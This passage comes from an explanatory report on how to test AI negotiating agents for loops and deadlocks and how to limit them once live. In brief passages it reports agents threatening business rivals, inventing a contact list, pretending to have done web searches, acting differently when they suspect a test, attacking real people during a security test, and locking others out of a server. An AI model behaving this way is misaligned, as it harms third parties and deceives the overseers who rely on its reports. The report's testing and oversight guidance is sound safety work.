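The buyer's agent withdraws its raise because the seller's cut of 3 is too small. The seller's agent then withdraws its cut, and they start again. They will never reach a price between 60 and 80, which would suit both.

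#### A repeated joint state

After every round, the first detector stores the joint state, which is everything that determines what the agents do next. The joint state after round 3 is the same as after round 1. Since the agents' rules are fixed, they must repeat rounds 2 and 3 forever. For scripted agents, a repeated state therefore proves there is a loop.

For language-model agents, the state includes the whole conversation, which grows with every message and so never repeats exactly. The tester has to compare summaries instead, which might include the latest prices, the other terms under discussion and whose turn it is. "My final price is 95" and "I can't go below 95" then count as the same position. A repeated summary is only a warning, because the model may still act differently next time.

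#### No narrowing of the gap

Two agents could avoid repeating a state by changing their offers by a cent each time, so a second detector measures progress. It raises an alarm if the smallest gap in the last *k* rounds is no smaller than the smallest gap before them. With *k* = 4, it raises the alarm in round 6, because the gap was already 38 in round 2. Requiring the gap to shrink by at least 1 would also catch the agents that move by a cent.

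A small *k* produces false alarms when agents spend a few messages asking questions or settling the delivery date, while a large *k* lets a loop run longer before anyone notices.

Agents working together on a task have no price gap to track, so the tester needs another measure of progress. Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents work together on live tasks. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file named after it. Four agents then spent more than eight hours each over four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A search for repeated states might have missed the problem because the agents tried different things, but a count of real contacts found would have stayed at zero.

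Albayaydh and Zhao's rule against thrashing would not have caught the bicycle loop. Neither agent ever makes two concessions in a row, so every message passes. Albayaydh and Zhao's fixed deadline would end the loop, but the two sides would still lose the deal.

#### A loop gain above 1

Suppose the developer repairs the buyer's agent so that, after its first raise, it changes its offer by 0.8 times the seller's last move. It raises the offer when the seller cuts its price and lowers the offer when the seller raises its price. In a rerun against the same seller's agent, they agree on 71 in the tenth round.

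The tester also has to try the repair against the other counterparties. One of them is a seller's agent that answers any reduction in the buyer's offer by raising its price 1.5 times as much. To see how the pair handles a mistake, the tester makes the seller's agent raise its price by 2 without cause. The buyer's agent then lowers its offer by 1.6, the seller's agent raises its price by 2.4, the buyer's agent lowers its offer by another 1.92, and the seller's agent raises its price by another 2.88.

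The third detector divides each move by the same agent's previous move. Here 2.4/2 and 2.88/2.4 both equal 1.2, so the loop gain is above 1. At that rate, a single increase would be about 12 after ten rounds.

Real logs are less regular, so averaging the ratio over several rounds is better than reacting to a single large move. Threats and insults have no natural unit of measurement. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues suggest having a separate language model read the logs and classify what it finds. They recommend comparing its judgments with human judgments on a sample, and repeating the comparison whenever the agents or their tasks change.

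#### A commitment outside the mandate

In a second repair, the developer prevents the buyer's agent from lowering its offers and lets it propose other terms if the price stalls. In the next rerun, the agents agree on 72 for the bicycle plus a maintenance plan at 15 a month for two years.

The price is within the limit, but the whole agreement costs 72 + 24 × 15 = 432, above the 80 that the buyer authorised. The fourth detector calculates what the principal would owe under each recorded commitment and compares it with the mandate. The buyer owes nothing because the stand-in for the acceptance tool only wrote the agreement to a log.

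This detector can only enforce limits that somebody has stated. The owner of the cleaning company in the earlier example had never told the agent about the 10,000 limit, so the detector would have allowed the contract for 45,000 worth of gloves. But a dry run also produces a list of deals for the owner to read. An owner who sees a year's supply of gloves on that list can add the missing limit before the agent goes live.

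### Replaying a failure

To repair a loop, the tester has to find its cause. One agent's log is often not enough, since the relevant information is spread across several agents. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues recommend recording every agent's actions, messages and intermediate results under a unique identity, so that investigators can tell identical copies of an agent apart. They also recommend saving checkpoints from which a long task can resume.

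The tester can restore a checkpoint from just before the failure, change one thing, and let the agents continue. A language model may respond differently each time, so the tester runs the agents from the checkpoint repeatedly, both with and without the change, and compares how often the loop returns.

This doesn't always identify one agent as the cause. The bicycle loop disappears if either the buyer's agent tolerates a cut of 3 or the seller's agent cuts by 4. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where the harm comes from a combination of individually reasonable actions. In practice, developers fix the agent they control.

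The test itself may also be at fault. Albayaydh and Zhao first measured a 70% success rate in one model's free-form negotiations. After they fixed the program that detected acceptances and reran the test, the rate was 90%. They read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements, so the true rate was about 97%. In one of the two, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms, but the program detected it only on a line of its own.

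They could correct this because they had kept the transcripts. In another of their experiments, three agents had to divide five tasks, and only one of 24 runs succeeded. They had kept no transcripts of these runs, so they could only infer from the code what had gone wrong.

### Checking every state

If the agents follow fixed rules, model checking can explore every state the system can reach, including states that repeated test runs may miss. The program starts from the opening state and follows every possible move until it finds no new states. A state where no agent can move although the task is unfinished is a deadlock. A cycle of states that the agents can repeat forever without finishing is a possible livelock. In both cases, the program can show the exact moves that lead there.

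The dining philosophers are an easy case to check. Each of the five forks is free, held by the philosopher on its left, or held by the one on its right, so there are at most 3⁵ = 243 arrangements. When everyone picks up the left fork first, the program finds the arrangement in which everyone holds one fork and waits for the other. When everyone picks up the lower-numbered fork first, the program checks every arrangement the philosophers can reach and finds no deadlock, which proves that none can occur. But the number of arrangements grows quickly, and with twenty philosophers there are up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

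No such exhaustive search is possible for language-model agents. A ten-word message with 1,000 options for each word could take 10³⁰ forms, and any of them might change the reply. The next message also depends on the whole conversation so far. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2025 guide that an agent may behave completely differently after several rounds than it did at the start, so testing it with individual prompts isn't enough, and testers have to sample whole conversations.

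Model checking still works for the protocol around the agents. The model checker can treat a language model as a player that might make any legal move. If the rules let both sides repeat an offer and set no deadline, the checker will find an endless loop at once. If the rules end the talks after 30 messages, no language model can keep them going longer. Sampling is then needed only to estimate how often the agents reach a deal in time, and on what terms.

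Albayaydh and Zhao chose a lighter method than model checking. Their software checks each message against the protocol's rules before delivering it, which is practical in live use but proves nothing about conversations that didn't take place. The checks made the smaller of their two models produce much more consistent results, cutting the standard deviation of its efficiency score from 0.152 to 0.083. The larger model's standard deviation fell from 0.066 to 0.058, which could easily be chance with 30 runs per condition.

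### Simulated markets and shared arenas

Researchers have built several environments where agents can interact without real consequences. Most are research simulations that test how a type of agent tends to behave, whereas a company's dry run tests the particular agent it is about to deploy.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built and released for others to use. Customers' agents look for a restaurant or a building contractor, and businesses' agents answer their questions and propose orders. The larger version has 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. A payment is a recorded message naming the proposal the customer's agent accepted. Customers gain only if the order includes everything they asked for, and the price counts against them, so overpaying and buying the wrong thing both lower the customer's score.

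When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, raising the number of results from three to a hundred cut customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave businesses that replied quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. One small model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought far too much.

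A check on recorded commitments would catch the excessive buying. But these findings concern poor choices rather than loops, and an agent that takes the first proposal has little time to enter a loop. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that haggle for longer. The models are also old now, and Bansal and colleagues ran each test only five times.

The Concordia contest was a better test of how agents deal with unfamiliar counterparties. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which 25 teams built agents around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The situations included merchants haggling over prices, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. In some runs, one contest agent joined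 a group that mostly followed another strategy. In others, copies of the agent formed the majority and dealt with a few outsiders.

Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers judged the agents on 14 scenarios they had withheld. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Agents did worse where they had to negotiate, persuade others or discourage antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during practice, which suggests that these teams had tuned their agents to the public scenarios.

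A company can make the same mistake by repairing an agent until it passes a fixed set of rehearsals. The buyer's agent in the bicycle example got past its first seller after one repair and then failed against the next. A company can guard against this by reserving some counterparties for a final test.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a British research programme with nearly £50 million in funding, is building a more ambitious arena, a physical space where agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade with one another, operate machines and sell real products, while red teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust Arena* listed a planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, but ARIA now expects to open the arena in early 2027, so there are no results yet. Because the agents will sell real products, the arena will be closer to a controlled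 live trial than to a dry run.

The technology companies NEC and XMPro have built a testbed for negotiation between firms. According to the Digital Twin Consortium's *Automated Negotiation with Digital Twins and MAGs*, it uses digital twins, which are software models of machines, supply chains and the like, to estimate what a proposed deal would be worth to each side. The testbed compares automated with conventional negotiation on how often the parties close a deal, how much they gain, and whether another deal could have helped one side without hurting the other. The consortium's description contains no results. The rate of closed deals would reveal an impasse but not a bad deal, so it needs to be paired with a check that each deal is within the agent's mandate.

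### Has a rehearsal caught a loop before launch?

None of these five projects documents a company finding a negotiating or bidding loop in its own system during a dry run and fixing it before launch. The worked examples in the 2025 guide are hypothetical, the Microsoft and Concordia studies tested research agents, and the other two projects have no results to report. The lack of cases is weak evidence of how often dry runs catch loops in practice, because a company has little reason to publicise a fault it fixed before any customer saw it.

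Two cases come close to a dry run that finds a loop in a product before deployment. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues found a deadlock in a three-party version of the MiCRO strategy and repaired it before comparing the strategy with its rivals, but this was a research program rather than a product. Anthropic tested its own models in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, where Claude threatened rivals. The company then left out the training it believed was responsible, and the behaviour disappeared when the test was repeated with Opus 4.8, but this failure was misconduct towards rivals rather than a loop.

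### Testing rules for trading algorithms

In finance, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) already requires something similar to a dry run. An investment firm must have a method for testing a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The method has to ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. Firms must test in an environment separate from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. Before launch, the firm also sets limits, much like a mandate, on the size, price and number of orders and on the positions the algorithm may build up.

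Firms must also test whether the algorithm works with the trading venue's system, including the part that matches buyers with sellers. But the regulation's articles on testing don't require a firm to run its algorithm against other firms' algorithms. A firm might instead use recorded prices, which don't react to new orders. It could then see how its algorithm would have handled the Flash Crash, but not whether the algorithm would help cause another one. Trading venues also bear some responsibility under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which has an article on testing members' algorithms to avoid disorderly trading.

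A firm must test again after a substantial change, but it isn't always obvious which changes count. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, counts any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risks, such as retraining a machine-learning component, switching data providers or entering a new market. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Albayaydh and Zhao see the same danger in negotiation, where a company may unknowingly change how its agent bargains by upgrading the underlying model.

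#### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had neither removed nor retested. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the code was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function called Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, and in 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

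In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached this server activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached Power Peg, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

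Knight's failure involved one program without a working stopping rule rather than two agents provoking each other, but a detector for commitments outside the mandate would still have caught it. Such a detector would flag a program that had bought 101 shares for a customer who ordered 100. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control of this kind, such as one comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it.

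A dry run of the new code alone would probably have missed the fault, because the seven servers with that code handled their orders correctly. To catch it, the dry run would have had to include the eighth server as it was, without the new code. Freezing the configuration is therefore only useful if somebody also checks that every machine going live has the version that passed.

From about 8:01 a.m. on the day of Knight's failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. In a dry run, an unexplained error message should count as a failure until someone finds its cause, even if every trade looks right.

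## How far can the result of a dry run be trusted?

Suppose a buyer's agent completes 300 rehearsed negotiations without a single loop. Loops may still happen, because a rare one can fail to turn up by luck. If a share *p* of negotiations loop, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

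For 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. An agent that handles 10,000 negotiations a day could pass all 300 and still loop 100 times a day. Lowering the bound to one loop a day would take 30,000 clean runs. A loop that occurs in 0.1% of negotiations has a 74% chance of never appearing in 300 runs, but would happen about ten times a day at 10,000 negotiations a day.

The bound also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real negotiations. Three hundred practice negotiations over one bicycle reveal little about how the agent will handle contracts for gloves. The count of clean runs restarts after each repair, because the earlier runs tested a different version of the agent.

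Testers can find some rare failures sooner by rehearsing risky cases more often. Suppose 2% of real negotiations have a very narrow bargaining range, and the agent loops in 10% of those and in no others. The overall rate is 0.2%, which 300 ordinary runs would miss 55% of the time. If all 300 runs had a narrow range, about 30 would loop. Multiplying that 10% by 2% would then give the overall rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, proposes this kind of sampling for failures that even a million simulated conversations would probably miss. The method works only if testers can guess which cases are risky.

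OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes AI agents that look for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. This adaptive search can find failures nobody had thought of, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur in ordinary use.

### Agents that nobody can copy

More runs against the same counterparty don't solve the problem, because whether two agents loop depends on how their rules interact. Suppose a tester runs 30 negotiations with each of ten sellers' agents and sees no loops. If some sellers' agents loop readily with this buyer and the rest never do, the tester effectively has a sample of ten agents, not 300 negotiations. Up to 26% of sellers' agents could still be the kind that loops. This figure also assumes that the ten were a random sample of the agents the buyer will meet, but testers usually have to use whatever agents are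 available.

Ideally, the tester would copy the real counterparties, but a supplier won't hand over its agent's prompt, memory and tools, let alone its reservation value. Reid and colleagues call this a joint evaluation gap, meaning that no single company can evaluate the whole system its agent is about to join.

A company can partly make up for this by simulating a range of plausible counterparties. Reid and colleagues consider this less realistic than a joint test, and the result depends heavily on what the tester assumes about other companies' agents. For example, if every simulated seller eventually concedes, the dry run will never show what the buyer's agent does when a seller doesn't concede.

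In a joint test, several companies put their actual agents into a shared sandbox and share the results. This removes much of the guesswork and brings in goals that really conflict, which Reid and colleagues consider necessary for failures such as deceptive bargaining to appear. However, the results could show competitors how a company bargains, though companies could use invented limits to protect their real ones. A company could also enter a milder agent than the one it plans to deploy.

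Someone would have to organise joint tests. For marketplaces, Reid and colleagues propose that the agreement between participants require joint testing and that the shared infrastructure provide the sandbox. Financial exchanges are a partial precedent, since EU rules already give them some responsibility for testing their members' algorithms. A freight broker and a trucking firm whose agents haggle by email have no marketplace operator, so they would have to arrange a test themselves or find an industry body willing to run one. Reid and colleagues list as an open problem the creation of arenas where independent organisations can run their own agents over long periods. ARIA's planned arena may become one of the first.

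### A high score for eating nothing

A dry run can also mislead because it measures the wrong thing. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, returned to the game they had used in DPBench. They ran 630 episodes with seven models or versions of models, at tables of five, ten and fifteen philosophers, and gave each episode a single score:

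reward = 1 if there was no deadlock + 0.5 × meals per philosopher per round − 0.3 × variance in meals − 0.1 × share of moves spent waiting.

An episode counted as a deadlock only if every philosopher held exactly one fork and was waiting for the other. Philosophers could therefore avoid deadlock without ever eating. The table shows the average results for five of the models in episodes with five philosophers.

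| Model | Deadlocks | Meals per philosopher per round | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 0.076 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 0.088 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 0.057 | 0.454 |

Mistral-Small's philosophers did not eat in any of the 30 episodes. The model earned 0.833 for avoiding deadlock in 83.3% of the episodes and lost 0.006 for waiting. Its final score of 0.827 was well above those of Gemini and GPT-5.4, whose philosophers did eat.

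Eating lowered scores under the formula. Claude's meals added 0.053 to its score on average, but the penalty for sharing them unevenly subtracted 0.063. It would have scored slightly higher with the same deadlocks and waiting but no meals. The same is true of the other three models in the table that ate.

In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored a perfect 1.0 under all nine conditions, although its philosophers also never ate. The software couldn't read the model's outputs as moves, so the philosophers did nothing. Because of this fault in the set-up, the result doesn't show how well the model coordinates, but anyone who looked only at the score would have thought it was the best model.

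A dry run for negotiating agents has the same weakness if it counts every negotiation without a loop as a success, because an agent that walks away after the first offer would pass every time. The tester can avoid this by reporting loops, lost deals and the gains from completed deals separately, as Hasan and BusiReddyGari recommend for deadlocks and meals. Lost deals are easier to identify in a dry run than in live use because the tester sets both sides' limits. The tester can also check the measure beforehand by testing an agent that never replies, since the measure is wrong if that agent passes.

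### When the simulator removes the stall

Some simulators intervene when agents get stuck. *AgentDynEx* (Ma, Sahni and colleagues, 2026) describes one for studying social situations, such as how students respond to homework rules. In the paper's pilot study, 22 of 28 simulations failed. Some got stuck because the professor never announced the homework and the students kept waiting for it.

AgentDynEx therefore reviews the simulation every 60 seconds. If the agents have stalled or gone off course, it makes a small change, or "nudge", either moving an agent to another room or making it say something. Across seven scenarios, simulations reached an average of 0.71 out of five milestones without nudges and 2.43 with automatic nudges. In one scenario, students had to form pairs, but they kept forgetting their commitments and agreeing to work with someone else. This continued until the simulation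 ended when there were no nudges, but with nudges the professor stepped in and helped the students settle their pairs.

The nudge suits researchers who want to see what the students do next. For someone testing whether agents can form pairs by themselves, the endless pairing is the result, and the nudge hides it. In the bicycle negotiation, a similar nudge might have the seller suggest the midpoint between the two offers whenever they stopped moving closer. The agents would reach a deal in the dry run and then loop in live use, where nobody makes that suggestion.

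Nudges can be hard to notice afterwards. AgentDynEx, for example, adds them to the simulation's record as ordinary events, so the agents react to them like any others. Help can also be less obvious, as when a test program restarts frozen runs or a tester discards runs that time out. A tester who wants to keep such help should log each use and count that run as a stall. If the live system will have the same kind of help, the tester can run the agents with and without it to learn how much they depend on it.

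### Do simulations predict live behaviour?

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, and this is becoming harder to check. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Suspecting a test can also make a model look less safe. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

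The most detailed evidence on how well simulations predict live behaviour comes from chatbots. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers compared how often the newer model misbehaved in these replies with how often it did so in real conversations after its release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

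When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7 of 13.

The predicted rates were less exact, though most were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a trick where the model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. They improved on that assumption mainly where rates changed a lot.

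Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and live environments. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. For a negotiating agent, it is therefore especially important that the stand-ins for email, payment and ordering tools behave like the real ones.

Better stand-ins seem possible. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues had one language model imitate the tools and another try to tell the imitation from a real session. At first, the second model mistook the imitation for the real session in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A company could similarly give its stand-in for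 a supplier's ordering system a record of the real system's past responses.

These results apply only loosely to bargaining. The main study simulated one reply at a time, with the user's earlier messages fixed, but a loop develops over many rounds as two agents react to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions, but people asking a chatbot for help behave differently from agents trying to get a better price. Even if the error stayed within the usual range, a forecast of 20 loops a day could turn out to be 100.

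Long negotiations may bring failures that short tests don't show. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Similarly, a dry run in which every negotiation ends within ten minutes would never show what happens when talks last several days and the principal lowers the limit halfway through, as in the server purchase example.

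A company can check how accurate its dry run was by recording the predicted rates of loops and lost deals before launch, then measuring the same rates in live negotiations. If live loops are five times as common as predicted, the company has reason to be more cautious about its next forecast and to look for what the dry run left out.

### What a single failure proves

All these limits make a clean result less trustworthy, but a failure is much stronger evidence. One loop proves that the two agents can loop under the conditions of the test, however many other runs are clean. A dry run is therefore useful even when its counterparties are unrealistic. A simulated seller that traps the buyer's agent may not resemble any real seller, but it exposes a weakness that the developer can often fix with little effort.

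A single failure doesn't show how common the problem is. One loop in 300 runs is compatible with about one to about 180 loops a day if the agents carry out 10,000 negotiations daily. The tester also has to rule out a fault in the set-up, such as a stand-in that rejects valid orders and makes the agent keep trying.

It is risky to dismiss a failure in a dry run on the grounds that the agent thought nothing was at stake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the security test it was taking. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers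 recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model suspected it was being simulated. By the same reasoning, a buyer's agent that knowingly exceeds its limit in a dry run needs repair, even if it wrote in its notes that the money wasn't real.

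## What stops a deadlock or an escalation once agents are live?

A dry run will miss some failures, so live agents need limits that hold no matter what the agents write to each other. Most of these limits belong in code rather than in a prompt, because an agent that is stuck may not follow an instruction to stop.

### Ending a deadlock

A round limit ends talks after a fixed number of messages. For example, *negotiate.v1*, the company Pier39's protocol for shoppers' agents that haggle with online stores, allows at most 30 messages per chat and one hour of silence. The limit stops an endless loop from using more messages, but the talks still end in an impasse.

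A known limit also encourages brinkmanship. If talks end after message 30, the agent that sends message 29 can make an offer that the other side can only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1 sellers took nearly all the gain by waiting for that moment. But if both agents hold out, one misjudged last offer loses the deal. A platform can make waiting riskier by ending talks at random, for example with a 10% chance before each round after the twentieth. Some talks will then end just short of a deal, because agents that need three more rounds will get them only 73% of the time.

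Timeouts help when agents hold something while they wait, like the two retailers that each reserved a truck or a warehouse slot. If both reservations expire together and both agents retry at once, they can collide again. Adding a random delay before each retry makes this less likely. Suppose each agent picks one of two waiting times after the first collision, one of four after the second and one of eight after the third. The chance that their picks match all three times is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64. The delay should come from a random-number generator rather than the model, since copies of a model tend to make the same choice. A shared booking order avoids the collision with less waiting, but agents from different companies may not have agreed on one.

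In a price stalemate, a mediator can propose a figure and ask each side privately whether it would accept. A buyer stuck at 65 and a seller stuck at 75 could both accept 70 without first conceding to each other. However, agents that expect the mediator to propose the midpoint have a reason not to concede beforehand. If the buyer is at 65, a seller that stays at 95 instead of dropping to 75 raises the midpoint from 70 to 80.

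Companies can also agree on a default outcome that applies if talks fail. A retailer and its supplier might keep trading at last year's price for another month to keep the shelves full. But if the supplier's costs have risen, last year's price suits the retailer, so its agent has no reason to settle.

### Escaping a stuck conversation

In October 2026, *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* tested whether sales agents could get out of a stuck conversation and still secure a meeting with a simulated executive at a cryptocurrency fund. Three agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro each drafted a message, then voted on which to send. Fixed rules determined the executive's decisions, and a language model only worded the replies. The simulation kept track of earlier messages and made the executive less receptive when the agents repeated themselves.

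The experiment examined three kinds of wasted work. In a polite loop, the agents keep rewording a pitch that has already failed. Malformed messages fail a format check, so a model has to rewrite them. A compliance deadlock forms when the counterpart demands a forbidden step, which in this experiment was following a link to a non-disclosure agreement.

The researchers ran six configurations five times each. In the last three, the executive always demanded the link before granting a meeting.

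| Configuration | Meetings | Median model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Three voting agents | 0 of 5 | 24 |
| Plus business rules and a director | 1 of 5 | 28 |
| Plus a reviewer and a format check | 2 of 5 | 32 |
| Link demanded, no recovery | 0 of 5 | 24 |
| Link demanded, model writes recovery message | 5 of 5 | 27 |
| Link demanded, fixed recovery message | 5 of 5 | 24 |

The business rules described how to present the product, and the director, another model call, set a strategy for each message. All three successes in the first half of the table came on the first message and took seven or eight calls. In the other seven runs with these additions, the agents fell into the same polite loop as before, and the extra calls made it 17% to 38% more expensive. With five runs per configuration, the differences in success could easily be due to chance. Malformed messages were a minor problem, as the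 format check rejected 11 in 20 runs and one rewrite fixed each of them.

Simple stopping rules limited the waste in every stuck run. One ended polite loops after four messages, and another detected the compliance deadlock when the executive demanded the link. In the runs with recovery, the software then deleted the agents' own record of the conversation and sent a fixed message. The executive's memory stayed intact, but the executive still granted the meeting every time. When a model wrote the recovery message, all five attempts failed an automatic check for required terms, so the software sent the fixed message instead. A reviewing model had approved four of the five.

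The contrast between 0 of 5 and 5 of 5 is weaker than it looks. The runs without recovery ended as soon as the software recognised the deadlock, so those agents had no further chance to escape. The researchers also knew the executive's rules and wrote the fixed message to satisfy them. Deleting the agents' record can't have affected the result, because the message didn't depend on the record and the executive never saw the record.

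The experiment supports using code to detect a deadlock and preparing the next step in advance. A real counterparty's rules are usually unknown, so that step might be a standard final offer or a call from a person.

### Ceilings, price bands and pauses

A ceiling on spending can stop a loop that nobody has noticed. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls to online services in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) traces the loop to a corrupted ledger entry that the agent kept trying to correct after a formatting tool failed on it.

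No other agent provoked this one, but a spending ceiling works the same way when two agents provoke each other. The calls cost about $3.30 each on average, so software that checked a $500 ceiling before every call would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, in under a minute. A ceiling that low would also interrupt legitimate work in an unusually busy month. As a second safeguard, Churchill recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve.

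Spending alerts may come too late. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent with full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyist computer network. It launched five large servers, then repeatedly duplicated the whole setup. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon's budget controls use billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. A rule that blocks large servers would have acted immediately, and an alert for each new server would have arrived within minutes.

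In an all-pay auction, a spending ceiling must count everything the agent could owe, including losing bids. But opponents may learn the ceiling. In the dollar auction, a rival that knows an agent must stop at 50 cents has good reason to keep bidding until the agent stops.

Agents can give away their limits in conversation. *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026), from the technology industry group MACH Alliance, describes a prototype in which a retailer's agent buys 100 tents for up to $94 each and explains its offers in prose, which can reveal private figures. The developers' test for leaks compares numerical values rather than text, because a model can write the same amount in many ways, such as "9.168k". Even without a leak, a supplier could work out the limit by noting where the agent stops each time. Varying the limit between deals makes this harder, but the agent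 will miss some good deals when the limit is lower.

Price bands set a lowest and a highest price, but they can't stop a runaway like the $23 million book if the band rises with the price. If a program may charge up to 20% more than the day before, a runaway price can still double in four days. A band based on the seller's costs avoids this problem, but when costs jump, it will block justified increases until someone updates it.

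Circuit breakers respond to activity across the whole market, such as how many customers' agents switch seller within a minute. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing requests first, then pausing the system if necessary. A five-second trading pause halted the fall in the Flash Crash. They would hide the thresholds so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But hidden thresholds also prevent companies from planning for pauses, and a false alarm delays everyone's ordinary business.

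An enforced delay between an agent's decision and its effect gives people time to intervene. It slows the rounds without lowering the loop gain. With a loop gain of 1.2, a price rises a thousandfold in 38 rounds, which takes 38 seconds at one round a second and more than six hours at one round every ten minutes. The delay also slows useful trades, and it can make agents overcorrect, as outdated figures do. Showing agents the orders still waiting to take effect would reduce that risk.

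A price cap can't stop sabotage, so the operator needs a way to cut off the agents' access. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists kill switches that operate independently of the agents and that the agents can't tamper with. Such switches matter because the agents in Anthropic's sabotage experiment locked one another out of a server, and an agent that can do that might also lock out its operator. Reid and colleagues add that shutting down an agent must also shut down any helpers it has launched, which could otherwise keep running unnoticed. Anthropic's service for managed agents limits how many can run at once and how far they can pass tasks down a chain. A sudden shutdown may leave files half changed or an order paid for but not shipped.

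### Before a deal becomes binding

Rechecking the agent's mandate when it committed to the server purchase would have caught the outdated $20,000 limit. A September proposal to the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, would also let principals publish a notice withdrawing an agent's authority. Systems that subscribe to these notices would have to halt deals in progress. Both methods need a working connection to the principal's system. If the connection fails, the agent must either stop trading or rely on limits that may be out of date.

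Reid and colleagues propose catching misunderstandings by having both agents restate the terms in a structured form before they commit. In the coffee example, the two restatements would differ, and software could stop the deal. The two companies must first agree on the form, including how to write units and dates. Restatements can't catch terms that both agents understand but a principal never wanted, such as the two-year maintenance plan for the bicycle.

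#### One point of commitment

An agent that negotiates with several suppliers at once also needs a rule for when it may accept an offer. In the MACH prototype, three suppliers competed to sell tents to the retailer. If the agent could close each negotiation independently, it would take the first acceptable offer, even if a cheaper one was about to arrive. No alarm would go off, because the price would be within the mandate and every message would be valid.

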